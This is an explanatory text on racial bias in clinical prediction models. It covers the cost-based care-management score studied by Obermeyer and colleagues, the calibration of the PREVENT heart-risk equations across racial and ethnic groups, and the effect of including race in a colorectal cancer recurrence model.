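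An auditor who looked only at who was selected would have missed this. Black patients were much sicker than White patients, with an average of 1.90 active conditions compared with 1.20. But they might have seemed to be favoured, because they made up 17.7% of those automatically identified and only 11.9% of the sample.

### Why equal costs meant unequal illness

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in medical costs a year than White patients. The difference was $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific conditions.

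A simplified example shows why a score that is sufficient for cost then fails for illness. Suppose that each condition adds $3,000 to annual costs in both groups, and that at every score Black patients cost $1,801 less than White patients with the same number of conditions. Write h for the average number of conditions among patients with a given score. If average costs at that score are equal, then

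3,000 × h(Black) − 1,801 = 3,000 × h(White),

so Black patients with that score have on average 0.6 more conditions. More accurate prediction of costs could not close this gap, because it follows from the costs being equal.

Black patients also had a different mix of spending, with lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest explanations from earlier research but did not test them in their own data. Poorer patients can struggle to get care even with insurance, because of transport, work or child care. Race may also affect care more directly, through doctors' perceptions of Black patients or Black patients' distrust of the health system. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

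Cost is a proxy outcome here, a recorded quantity that stands in for what the decision is about. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) call a proxy biased if even the best possible prediction of it that uses group membership violates sufficiency for the true outcome. They experimented with 48,784 synthetic patient-years that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, generated to resemble the original data. They treated the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased proxy for health.

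Mhasawade and colleagues first trained a model to predict costs without using race. At the 55th percentile of its scores, Black patients had lower costs than White patients but more chronic conditions. When the researchers added race to the inputs, costs at that percentile became equal, which an auditor who checked only costs would have recorded as an improvement, but the gap in chronic conditions widened. A model that uses race can learn that Black patients cost less than White patients with similar records. It then gives Black patients lower scores, so they have to be sicker to reach any given score.

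### How much difference the gap made

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on enrolment with a simulation. They replaced White patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it whenever the White patient had fewer chronic conditions, and stopped when the next pair were equally sick. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

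The 46.5% figure shows how large the gap was, but a better score would probably produce a smaller change. The simulation ranks patients by conditions recorded during the year the score was supposed to predict, which no algorithm could know in advance. It also only replaces White patients with Black patients, whereas a score based on illness would bring in some sicker White patients too.

In principle, doctors could have corrected the score. In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, an online collection of reports on AI failures, Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", partly because health systems are also meant to rely on doctors' expertise. The hospital's enrolment records allow a partial check of whether doctors corrected the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. With the same number of patients enrolled at each score percentile, their share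 would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each percentile, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted conditions.

Doctors therefore corrected only a little of the gap. They also did not select sicker patients overall, as measured by active chronic conditions. Enrolled patients accounted for 3.3% of these conditions, compared with 3.4% under random selection and 6.4% under selection by predicted conditions. Doctors may have considered needs that a count of conditions leaves out, and administrative rules also affected who could enrol.

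### Changing what the model predicts

To isolate the effect of the predicted outcome, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients and inputs, again without race. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. They trained each model on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores.

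| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Compared with the model for total cost, the model for chronic conditions captures 41% more of the conditions and 27% less of the costs. These differences are not trivial, although the researchers emphasise that the models perform similarly on all three outcomes while the Black share of the group nearly doubles. A hospital that changed the predicted outcome would choose a noticeably different set of patients.

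A higher Black share does not show that the new model is sufficient for illness. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, tested sufficiency more directly on the synthetic data. They converted the commercial score into an expected number of conditions, using the same conversion for everyone. On average, the converted score predicted 1.35 conditions, and patients had 1.36. But it underpredicted conditions by 0.65 more for Black patients than for White patients.

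The researchers then looked at smaller sets of patients with similar medical histories. In one set, most patients had high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and the score underpredicted illness in both races. This set included 49% of Black patient-years but 33% of White ones, which explains part of the overall gap. Within the set, the score still underpredicted Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'.

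Modenesi and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. Predicting conditions instead of cost reduced the racial gap by 0.47 conditions, leaving 0.13. It also removed a gap between the sexes, in which the cost model had overpredicted women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's. Comparing patients only by race would not have revealed this second gap. These figures come from synthetic data and may not carry over exactly to real patients.

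The manufacturer confirmed the original finding on its own data. Among 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, it found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to replace cost with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They kept the rest of the model and did not add race or a fairness constraint.

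A developer who has only cost as an outcome to predict can still choose the model's inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models on the synthetic data to predict cost. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who had at least three chronic conditions in the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

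Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving out an input helps if, roughly, among patients who are otherwise alike, the input is associated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the opposite direction or not at all. Suppose two patients have the same recorded illnesses, but the health system has spent less on one of them. A model that uses past costs will predict lower future costs for that patient, who may be just as sick. Removing race can make a score less sufficient for the outcome in the training data but, if that outcome is a biased proxy, fairer for the true one.

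### The case for predicting cost

Whether the score counts as biased under the sufficiency criterion depends on the outcome chosen, because the definition doesn't specify what Y should be. If an insurer used the score to forecast spending, cost would be the right outcome and the score would nearly pass. The hospital used it to find patients with complex health needs, and for that purpose it failed.

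Developers had reasons to choose cost. Care-management programmes exist partly to save money, and patients with the highest future costs might offer the largest savings. Sicker patients generally cost more, and insurers record costs in their claims data. Predicting cost was also standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies used similar models.

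Total cost is a questionable target even for a health system that cares only about savings. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management works mainly by preventing crises that put patients in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost is closer to what these programmes can reduce. In the retraining experiment, predicting avoidable cost instead of total cost raised the Black share of the highest-risk group from 14.1% to 21.0%. Much of the change therefore did not require giving up cost as the goal.

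In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) advise organisations to write down two targets for every algorithm: the ideal target, which is what the decision-maker needs to know, and the actual target, which is the variable the algorithm predicts. In their work with dozens of organisations, they found that a mismatch between the two was a far more common cause of bias than poor prediction for under-represented groups. Checking calibration for the actual target cannot reveal such a mismatch. To detect it, somebody first has to decide what the ideal target is and find a way to measure it.

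### Illness, need and benefit

The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for need. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge in the playbook that patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap at equal scores was larger than the recorded gap of 4.8 conditions against 3.8. A model trained on diagnoses would also score undiagnosed patients too low. Blood tests don't depend on a diagnosis, but they only cover patients who get tested.

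One organisation in the playbook found a partial solution when it wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with poorly controlled diabetes. A model trained on all patients would have treated those without a blood sugar test as if their results were normal. The organisation instead trained its model only on tested patients, used it to predict results for the untested, and planned to send home testing kits to those with the highest predictions. In early results, the untested patients with the highest predictions were disproportionately patients of colour and people from lower-income neighbourhoods.

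A count of conditions also gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure, and it does not show whether extra help would improve either. Obermeyer and colleagues note that finding the patients who would benefit most is a causal question. Health systems avoid that question by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most.

Researchers can test this assumption when they have data from a randomised trial. *The High-benefit Approach* (2025) uses SPRINT, a large trial in which intensive blood pressure treatment reduced cardiovascular risk by 25% compared with standard treatment. A conventional rule would target everyone with a systolic pressure of at least 130 mmHg. The article instead estimates how much treatment would reduce each person's risk, so that doctors could target those with the most to gain, who may not be the people the conventional rule selects.

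For care management, much of this evidence is missing. *Challenges in predicting future high-cost patients for care management interventions* (2023) notes that little is known about how well organisations' methods of choosing patients work. The 2019 study gives strong evidence that predicting cost understated Black patients' illness, but it does not show that enrolling the patients with the most conditions would improve health more than enrolling another group.

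### Practice since 2019

The study prompted at least one other vendor, Milliman (2020), to test its MARA risk models for racial bias using similar measures. These models do not use past costs as inputs, which Milliman says prevents patients from getting high scores because of poor care rather than illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later supported a similar approach, but leaving cost out of the inputs does not settle which outcome a model should predict.

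Researchers have also tried to make outcomes easier to compare before building a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method called AEquity on 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. The method compares total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions to find which would produce the least bias. A hospital with limited data could use such a method, but its staff would still have to choose the outcomes to compare.

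Care-management scores still commonly predict cost. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (2026) describes current practice in Medicaid, the public insurance programme that covers more than 80 million Americans, many of them disabled or on low incomes. Medicaid care-management programmes typically target 3% to 5% of members, usually selecting them with scores that predict future costs or future emergency and hospital visits.

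## The PREVENT heart-risk equations across racial and ethnic groups

PREVENT is a set of equations that estimate a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease over the next 10 or 30 years. The American Heart Association published it in 2023 for adults aged 30 to 79 who have not had the disease. It gives separate estimates for heart failure, atherosclerotic disease (mainly heart attacks and strokes) and the two combined, called total cardiovascular disease. Doctors enter facts such as age, cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney function, diabetes, smoking and current use of blood pressure drugs or statins. They can also add urine albumin, HbA1c and an index of how deprived the patient's neighbourhood is. The equations differ for men and women but do not use race.

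Unlike the care-management score, PREVENT predicts the outcomes doctors want to prevent, which are heart attacks, strokes and heart failure. Researchers have to check whether, in every racial and ethnic group, 5% of people with a predicted risk of 5% go on to have one of these outcomes.

### Why PREVENT replaced the Pooled Cohort Equations

PREVENT's predecessor, the Pooled Cohort Equations, were published with a national guideline in 2013. They predicted only atherosclerotic disease and applied only from age 40. As Au and colleagues note, the developers used data on Black and White adults only. They wrote separate equations for each group, so Asian and Hispanic patients had none of their own. Critics also objected to using race at all. Gauen, Petito and colleagues (2026) point out in *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults* that race is a social category that tracks genes, behaviour and experience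 of racism imprecisely. Including it also meant that two patients with identical readings could get different risk estimates, and so different treatment.

The older equations were badly calibrated too. In Yan and colleagues' study of 298,276 patients aged 40 to 79, the older equations overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, although they ranked patients about as well as PREVENT did. Among the veterans studied by Mathew and colleagues, an increase of 10 percentage points in predicted risk corresponded to an increase of only about 5 points in observed risk (the slope of 0.51). The slopes were similar across racial groups, so applying the same correction to everyone's predicted risk could have removed much of the error.

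Removing race, however, could lead PREVENT to underestimate risk in Black patients. Sadiya Khan, who led PREVENT's development, acknowledged this concern in Northwestern University's *New Tool Predicts Cardiovascular Disease Risk More Accurately* (2025), noting that experiencing racism raises cardiovascular risk. The developers included the optional deprivation index to try to capture such social causes without using race.

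Errors in the equations matter more now that treatment depends on them. According to *The coverage gap in PREVENT*, three major American guidelines use the equations, for high blood pressure, abnormal cholesterol, and the combination of heart, kidney and metabolic disease. One threshold determines who can start two newer classes of medicine, SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 drugs.

### Five validations

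*Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* reports that PREVENT's developers used data on 3.2 million adults, of whom 13% were Black, 5% Hispanic and 3% Asian. In their own tests, calibration was similar across racial and ethnic groups. Other researchers have since tested PREVENT on patients with a different mix of backgrounds. Hong, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice*, used records from the Duke University Health System in North Carolina, where about a quarter of patients were Black. Gauen and colleagues studied adults in their thirties who belonged to Kaiser Permanente Southern California, the health plan that Au and colleagues also used.

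| Study | Patients | How observed risk was estimated | Calibration for total cardiovascular disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 361,778 in Northern California, aged 30–79 | Share of patients with an event | Slope: Asian 0.84, Hispanic 1.02, Black 1.16, White 1.18 |
| Mathew and colleagues | 2,500,291 veterans aged 30–79, 94% men | Cumulative incidence, allowing for other deaths | Slope: 1.09 overall, 1.29 in Black veterans |
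| Hong and colleagues | 406,230 in North Carolina | Kaplan-Meier | Predicted/observed well below 1 in Black patients |
| Au and colleagues | 542,848 in Southern California, aged 30–79 | Kaplan-Meier | Predicted/observed: White 0.84, Pacific Islander 0.86, Asian 1.18 |
| Gauen and colleagues | 161,202 in Southern California, aged 30–39 | Kaplan-Meier | Predicted/observed: Black 0.54, White 0.96, Asian and Pacific Islander 0.96, Hispanic 1.07 |

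The results of Yan and Au agree, even though the numbers 0.84 and 1.18 appear in both for opposite groups. A slope below 1 in Yan's study and a ratio above 1 in Au's both mean that PREVENT overestimated risk. If the errors were roughly proportional at every score, White patients in both health systems had about 1.4 times the risk of Asian patients with the same score. Both teams still described PREVENT's overall performance as good.

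Yan and colleagues found almost no difference between Black and White patients. Harris and colleagues report a difference among veterans, with a slope of 1.29 for Black veterans. If the line passes through the origin, a predicted risk of 10% would correspond to an actual risk of about 13% for Black veterans and 11% for veterans overall. Mathew and colleagues call the slopes "similar across race and ethnic groups", so the conclusion depends partly on how large a difference a researcher will tolerate. The C statistic would not have revealed the difference, since it was slightly higher in Black veterans (0.68) than in White veterans (0.65).

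Missing data was another problem in the Duke study. In 127,151 patients with complete records, the C statistic was 0.77 for both men and women. In the larger group, Hong and colleagues filled each gap with the median for patients of the same race and sex. The equations then ranked patients almost as well but underestimated risk more. *The coverage gap in PREVENT* argues that filling in values cannot solve the problem, because whether a patient has had a blood test is itself related to risk. The method also reintroduces race, since a Black and a White patient with the same missing reading can get different replacement values and therefore different risk estimates.

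The Duke researchers, quoted in AJMC's *PREVENT Equations Show Strong CVD Risk Prediction in EHR Data* (2026), recommend using PREVENT mainly to decide which patients to contact or refer. They advise health systems to check calibration in each subgroup first, particularly where treatment depends on a risk threshold.

### Adults in their thirties

Gauen and colleagues applied both clinical and fairness measures to the same patients. They defined algorithmic fairness as similar discrimination and calibration across racial and ethnic groups, and PREVENT met the standard for discrimination but not for calibration.

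The researchers measured the fairness of the equations' discrimination by concordance imparity, which is the highest group's C statistic minus the lowest. The C statistics ranged from 0.68 in White adults to 0.72 in Black adults and in Asian and Pacific Islander adults, a difference of 0.04. The researchers judged this fair, but the confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.22 did not rule out a large difference.

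Calibration was much less equal across groups. Average predicted risk was 0.54 of observed risk in Black adults (confidence interval 0.48 to 0.65), while the ratios in the other groups ranged from 0.96 to 1.07. The researchers fitted a straight line to observed and predicted risk in each group. The slope was 1.84 for Black adults and 0.92 for White adults, with intercepts close to zero. A predicted risk of 2% therefore corresponded to an observed risk of about 3.7% in Black adults and 1.8% in White adults, a twofold difference that violates sufficiency.

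At a treatment threshold of 3.5%, a Black adult who just qualifies has an actual risk of about 6.4%, compared with about 3.2% for a White adult. Yet sensitivity, the share of future cases that score above the threshold, was highest in Black adults at every threshold tested. Black adults had higher blood pressure and poorer kidney function on average, which raised their scores and put a larger share of their future cases above the threshold. An auditor who compared only sensitivity would have concluded that PREVENT served Black adults best. Even at 3.5%, though, PREVENT missed at least three quarters of future cases in every group.

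Gauen and colleagues suggest that discrimination may matter more than calibration to a health system with a fixed budget, which only needs to know whom to help first. That is true within a group, but a health system ranks all its patients together. If Black patients have twice the risk of White patients with the same score, it will rank the Black patients too low. C statistics calculated separately for each group cannot detect this, because they only compare patients within the same group.

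Zhang and Weiss (2022) devised concordance imparity in *Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship*. Their algorithm pairs each patient with every other patient, regardless of group, wherever it is possible to tell who had the event first. Gauen's race-specific C statistics appear to leave out pairs of patients from different racial groups.

### The "fair calibration" test

Zhang and Weiss designed their measures for censored data, in which some patients leave before researchers know whether they will have the outcome. Common fairness measures such as equalised odds need a known outcome for everyone. Their two-step test of "fair calibration" uses Kaplan-Meier estimates instead.

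1. Researchers divide each group into tenths by predicted risk, using separate cut-offs for each group. They compare predicted and observed risk in each tenth with the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. If no group shows a statistically significant mismatch, the score passes.
2. If any group does, researchers calculate the prediction error in each tenth and compare the groups two at a time with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. If the errors are similar in every pair of groups, the score still passes.

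The Hosmer-Lemeshow step tests calibration by group. The Wilcoxon step is closer to sufficiency, because predictions can pass it despite being wrong, as long as the error is the same size and direction in every group.

PREVENT failed both tests. It passed the Hosmer-Lemeshow test only for Asian and Pacific Islander adults. Its errors differed significantly between Black adults and each of the other three groups, but were similar among those three.

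The Wilcoxon step compares groups at the same rank rather than at the same score, so it does not quite test sufficiency. Suppose everyone's actual risk is double the prediction. The score is then sufficient, and each error equals the predicted risk. If predicted risks in the ten tenths run from 1% to 10% in group A and from 2% to 20% in group B, group B has the larger error in all ten comparisons. The test gives a p-value of 0.002, and the score would be judged biased.

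The opposite mistake is also possible. If group A stays the same but the errors in group B also run from 1 to 10 points, the errors match in every tenth and the score passes. However, a score of 10% corresponds to an actual risk of 20% in group A, where it falls in the top tenth, and 15% in group B, where it falls in the fifth tenth. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by comparing calibration curves at the same predicted risk.

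Significance tests bring another difficulty. The Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic adds up, over the ten tenths,

n × (observed − predicted)² / (predicted × (1 − predicted)),

where n is the number of patients in the tenth. The same error therefore counts for more in a larger group. If observed risk is 20% above predicted risk throughout and the outcome is rare, the error adds about 0.04 for each predicted event. That is 4 in a group with 100 predicted events and 40 in a group with 1,000. Chance alone usually contributes 8 to 10, and a group fails at roughly 15 to 18, so the small group would probably pass and the large one would certainly fail.

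Something similar may have happened in Gauen's data. Mean calibration was 0.96 in both the 43,385 White adults and the 20,137 Asian and Pacific Islander adults, but only the larger group failed the test. The two groups' errors may also have been spread differently across the tenths.

Whether a score passes can also depend on the cut-off for the Wilcoxon test. Zhang and Weiss require a p-value above 0.5, while Gauen and colleagues give 0.05 in their methods but 0.5 in the legend of their flow chart. A score can pass at 0.05 because there are too few data to show a difference. If the cut-off is 0.5, two groups with equally accurate predictions would fail about half the time by chance, and comparing four groups takes six tests, which makes a chance failure more likely. PREVENT fails under either cut-off, because the differences for Black adults were significant even at 0.05. The ratio of 0.54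 is more informative than this result because it shows the size and direction of the error.

### Age, ethnic categories and follow-up

Studies that cover ages 30 to 79 can miss an error among younger adults, because older patients have most of the events and so largely determine the overall ratio. The error in Gauen's study is also large only in relative terms. Ten-year risk for people in their thirties is about 1% or 2%, so a prediction of half the true risk is off by about one percentage point or less. An error of that size would be hard to notice in a group with a 15% risk.

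Gauen's patients may not be typical of their age group either. Of about 1.07 million plan members aged 20 to 39 without earlier disease, the researchers excluded 75% because a measurement was missing or outside the range PREVENT accepts. Young adults who get cholesterol and kidney tests may have a medical reason for them. If doctors tested young Black adults only when they were sicker, part of the gap would come from who gets tested.

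Broad ethnic categories can hide errors in opposite directions. PREVENT appeared well calibrated in Gauen's combined category of Asian and Pacific Islander adults, with a predicted-to-observed ratio of 0.96. Au and colleagues studied the two groups separately in the same health plan, though over a wider age range, and found that PREVENT overestimated risk in Asian adults (1.18) and underestimated it in Pacific Islander adults (0.86). Among Asian subgroups, the ratio ranged from 1.04 in Southeast Asian adults other than Vietnamese adults to 1.39 in Korean adults, and was 1.29 in Chinese adults.

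In an even clearer example from Yan and colleagues, Filipino and Mexican patients had similar ages, blood pressure, cholesterol, kidney function and rates of diabetes, so PREVENT gave them similar scores. The slope was 1.01 in Mexican patients but 0.77 in Filipino patients, whose risk PREVENT overestimated. The difference came from something that was not among PREVENT's inputs.

Dividing patients into smaller groups makes the results less precise. Yan's 861 Puerto Rican patients had only 44 events, and the confidence interval for their slope ran from 0.54 to 1.36. This range is compatible with good calibration, but also with serious error in either direction.

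The choice of measure can also hide errors. In Yan's study, average predicted risk was at least 1.23 times observed risk in every Asian subgroup. Yet the calibration slope for Asian Indian patients was almost perfect, at 0.99. Their calibration line evidently had the right steepness but lay below the diagonal.

Incomplete follow-up may have exaggerated that overestimate. Yan's observed risks match the simple share of patients who had an event. For example, 2,249 of 40,897 Hispanic patients had one, or 5.5%, and the researchers compare this with a predicted ten-year risk of 5.8%. But those patients were followed for only 7.7 years on average. Events after patients left are missing, which makes PREVENT look more prone to overestimation than it is. Au and colleagues allowed for incomplete follow-up, and their ratio for Chinese adults was 1.29, compared with 1.54 in Yan's study.

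### Treatment during follow-up

PREVENT accounts for whether patients already use statins, but many start later, and statins prevent some heart problems that would otherwise occur. Suppose two groups both have a 10% risk without treatment, and statins reduce it by a quarter. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other start statins soon after their risk is calculated, the observed risks will be 8% and 9.5%. A score of 10% correctly estimates untreated risk in both groups, but it will seem to overestimate risk more in the group that got better care. Training a new model on these outcomes would build the difference in care into its scores.

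*PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2025) separately analyzed patients who did and did not take statins during follow-up. ConsultantLive's *Pooled cohort equations outperform PREVENT in predicting ASCVD risk without statins* reports that PREVENT underestimated risk in patients who took none, and that the older Pooled Cohort Equations came closer. This matters because doctors deciding whether to prescribe a statin want to know the patient's risk without one. However, patients who never start a statin differ from those who do, so their outcomes do not show what would have happened to statin users without treatment.

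The analyses by Yan, Au and Gauen do not separate patients by later treatment. If Black patients were less likely to start statins than White patients with the same scores, unequal care could explain part of the underestimation of Black patients' risk.

### Deaths from other causes

The Kaplan-Meier method treats people who die of other causes as having left the study, which can make PREVENT look less accurate than it is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people die of cancer early in the study and 80 of the remaining 800 later have a heart attack. PREVENT is designed to predict the share of all 1,000 people who have a heart attack, which is 8%, but the Kaplan-Meier estimate is 10%. If PREVENT correctly predicted 8%, a researcher who divided that prediction by the Kaplan-Meier estimate would get 0.8 and wrongly conclude that PREVENT underestimates risk.

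Deaths from other causes cannot account for much of the gap among adults in their thirties. Roughly half of the Black adults would have to die of other causes during the study to double the group's observed rate. Such deaths also cannot explain the gap among veterans, because Mathew and colleagues used a method that allows for them.

Harris and colleagues propose a further explanation, which remains a hypothesis. PREVENT's developers treated all deaths from other causes as a single category. In effect, the rate of such deaths in the equations is a weighted sum,

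λ(other) = w₁λ(cancer) + w₂λ(overdose) + w₃λ(injury) + …,

and the weights reflect the mix of causes among the people whose data the developers used. Cancer shares some predictors with heart disease, such as smoking and diabetes, while overdose and suicide are linked more to psychiatric illness and deprivation. If PREVENT assumes that a smoker with diabetes may well die of cancer first, it will lower that person's cardiovascular risk accordingly. The adjustment could be too large in a population where other deaths come mostly from overdose, suicide and injury.

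Harris and colleagues therefore expect PREVENT to underestimate risk in Black patients, veterans and poorer patients, and to overestimate it in some Asian groups where cancer dominates the mix of deaths. The validations broadly fit this pattern. Harris and colleagues also cite *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024), which used a national sample where cancer also dominated. It accounted for deaths from other causes and found a slope of 1.13 and no dramatic failures in subgroups. Harris and colleagues accept that this is not direct evidence, and that risk factors missing from PREVENT could produce the same pattern.

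There are reasons to doubt that the effect is large. Other things being equal, more overdose deaths would leave fewer people alive to have a heart attack, which should make PREVENT overestimate risk. The hypothesis holds only if the mix of causes outweighs this. If 20% of patients die of other causes at a steady rate over ten years, these deaths reduce the share who have a cardiovascular event by only about 10%. For the mechanism to make predictions too low by a factor of 1.29, PREVENT's predictions would have to be based on about 40% of patients dying of other causes when in reality none do. Harris and colleagues expect the error to be small in younger patients, but the widest gap so far is among people in their thirties.

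Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by rebuilding PREVENT with deaths from other causes divided into at least two categories, cancer and everything else. Harris and colleagues say that most of the original cohorts recorded cause of death, so this is feasible, although death certificates contain errors. Researchers would then compare the old and new equations in patients whose causes of death they know. If the hypothesis is right, the gaps should shrink most in groups with many deaths from overdose, suicide and injury, whereas unchanged gaps would mean that something else is causing them.

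### Attempts to close the gaps

In Gauen's study, adding neighbourhood deprivation to PREVENT did not help. Mean calibration, the ratio of predicted to observed risk, moved only from 0.54 to 0.55 in Black adults. In Hispanic adults, whose risk PREVENT already slightly overestimated, it rose from 1.07 to 1.10. About 25% of both Black and Hispanic adults lived in the two most deprived tenths of neighbourhoods, compared with 7% of White adults, so the deprivation index could not correct an underestimate that affected Black but not Hispanic adults. Gauen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which individual information about social circumstances modestly improved calibration in Black and White participants.

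Au and colleagues tested the full version of PREVENT, which adds HbA1c, the urine test and deprivation. The ratio of predicted to observed risk moved closer to 1 for Asian adults, from 1.18 to 0.96, but further from 1 for White adults, from 0.84 to 0.63. White adults' observed risk relative to their predictions rose from 1.4 to 1.5 times that of Asian adults, so the departure from sufficiency grew even though calibration improved for Asian adults. Most patients in both groups had no HbA1c or urine result, so the test provides little evidence about how the full version performs with complete data.

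Harris and colleagues report that, at Duke, including race, social factors and their interactions "did not materially change results", but they give no figures. This is surprising because a regression refitted with a term for race should match average predicted risk to average observed risk in each racial group, at least in the data used to fit it. The result may mean that errors within each group remained, or that the correction did not carry over to new patients.

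Recalibration helped only modestly at Duke and partly corrected the gap among Black veterans. Applying the same adjustment to everyone cannot close a gap between groups. If Gauen and colleagues had raised every prediction enough to be right on average for Black adults, the ratio would have become about 1.8 for White adults and 2.0 for Hispanic adults.

Separate adjustments for each group could close the gaps in average risk, and Yan and colleagues suggest considering them. But they would make the estimates depend on race again, which PREVENT's developers set out to avoid. They would also be hard for most hospitals to estimate. Gauen and colleagues had only 203 events among Black adults in a health plan with millions of members, and most hospitals would have far fewer.

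## Removing race from a cancer recurrence model and a kidney function equation

A score that leaves out race, as PREVENT does, gives patients with identical readings the same number, but that number can correspond to different risks in different groups. Better modelling cannot always prevent this, because the remaining inputs may contain too little information about group membership.

Medical researchers have resolved this conflict in opposite ways. In a 2023 study of colorectal cancer, researchers criticised leaving race out because predictions became less accurate for minority patients. In 2021, American kidney specialists recommended removing race from the standard estimate of kidney function, although in tests the new estimates were typically too low for Black patients and too high for others.

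### Predicting the return of colorectal cancer

A model that predicts whether colorectal cancer will return after surgery can help doctors decide how closely to monitor each patient. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) built such models from the records of 4,230 members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California. All had surgery for stage I to III tumours between 2008 and 2013.

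Within three years, the cancer returned in 9.5% of White patients and in 12.5% to 13.8% of patients in the other groups. Stage at diagnosis explains little of this difference, because the share of patients with stage III cancer was 26% to 29% in every group. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Guideline-Concordant Care and Clinical Outcomes* also found more recurrences in Black patients at another cancer centre, but the association was only marginally significant after adjustment for clinical and socioeconomic differences.

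Khor and colleagues compared four models. The first left out race. The second included race and allowed its effect to vary with cancer stage. The third allowed the effect of every predictor to vary by race, and the fourth used a separate model for each group. The researchers split the patients into five parts and predicted recurrences in each part with models fitted to the other four parts.

The model without race was almost perfectly calibrated overall, with a slope of 1.00, but the slope among Black patients was 1.51 (confidence interval 1.08 to 1.93). The narrow interval around the overall intercept suggests the researchers fitted a straight line to the risks themselves. If so, when predicted risk rose by 10 percentage points, observed risk among Black patients rose by about 15. Adding race reduced their slope to 1.09 (0.76 to 1.45).

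The researchers also tested a decision threshold of 5%, which is low because missing a recurrence does far more harm than doing an unneeded test. In the table, the first figure is for the model without race and the second for the model that added race and its interaction with stage.

| Measure | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,249 | 554 | 937 | 490 |
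| Recurrence within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| AUC | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 0.72 → 0.71 | 0.72 → 0.71 |
| Recurrences missed | 3.1% → 7.9% | 8.3% → 7.0% | 12.0% → 9.2% | 10.0% → 1.6% |
| False positive rate | 69.1% → 64.1% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 64.4% → 81.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 13.0% → 13.3% | 20.1% → 18.1% | 16.9% → 16.3% | 16.3% → 14.4% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.8% → 97.6% | 95.6% → 95.4% | 93.6% → 93.9% | 96.0% → 98.7% |
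| Net benefit, as % of the maximum | 62.7 → 60.4 | 72.5 → 70.9 | 65.2 → 66.2 | 65.7 → 67.5 |

Without race, the model missed a larger share of recurrences in every minority group than in White patients, and the largest share in Hispanic patients. Of the Hispanic patients whose risk it predicted to be below 5%, 6.4% had a recurrence. That is higher than correct predictions would give on average, but the confidence interval runs from 3.3% to 9.5%, so the excess could be due to chance. Adding race lowered the figure only slightly, to 6.1%. Monitoring every Hispanic patient closely would have given a net benefit of 67.5, higher than any of the four models achieved.

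### Who gained when the model used race

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures, such as calibration, predictive values and missed recurrences. The AUC gap between the best and worst groups also narrowed, from 0.073 to 0.047, but only because the AUC for Black patients fell. No group's AUC rose, so the narrower gap is hard to count as a gain for anyone.

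Including race mostly shifted missed recurrences from other groups to White patients. Multiplying the rates in the table by the number of recurrences in each group suggests that each model missed about 34 in total. About 7 of these were in White patients and 27 in the other groups without race, compared with about 17 and 17 with it. The model with race comes closer to treating patients whose cancer returns equally, but it does worse for White patients, who were half the cohort.

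At the 5% threshold, adding race to the model lowered net benefit for Black patients. The model with race identified about one more recurrence among them but also flagged about 47 more patients whose cancer did not return, and a 5% threshold allows only 19 such false positives per additional recurrence found. Among Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, it identified about five more recurrences, with about 15 extra false positives for each, so net benefit rose.

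Adding race also widened the gap in false positive rates from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points, so the model without race was fairer on that part of the separation criterion.

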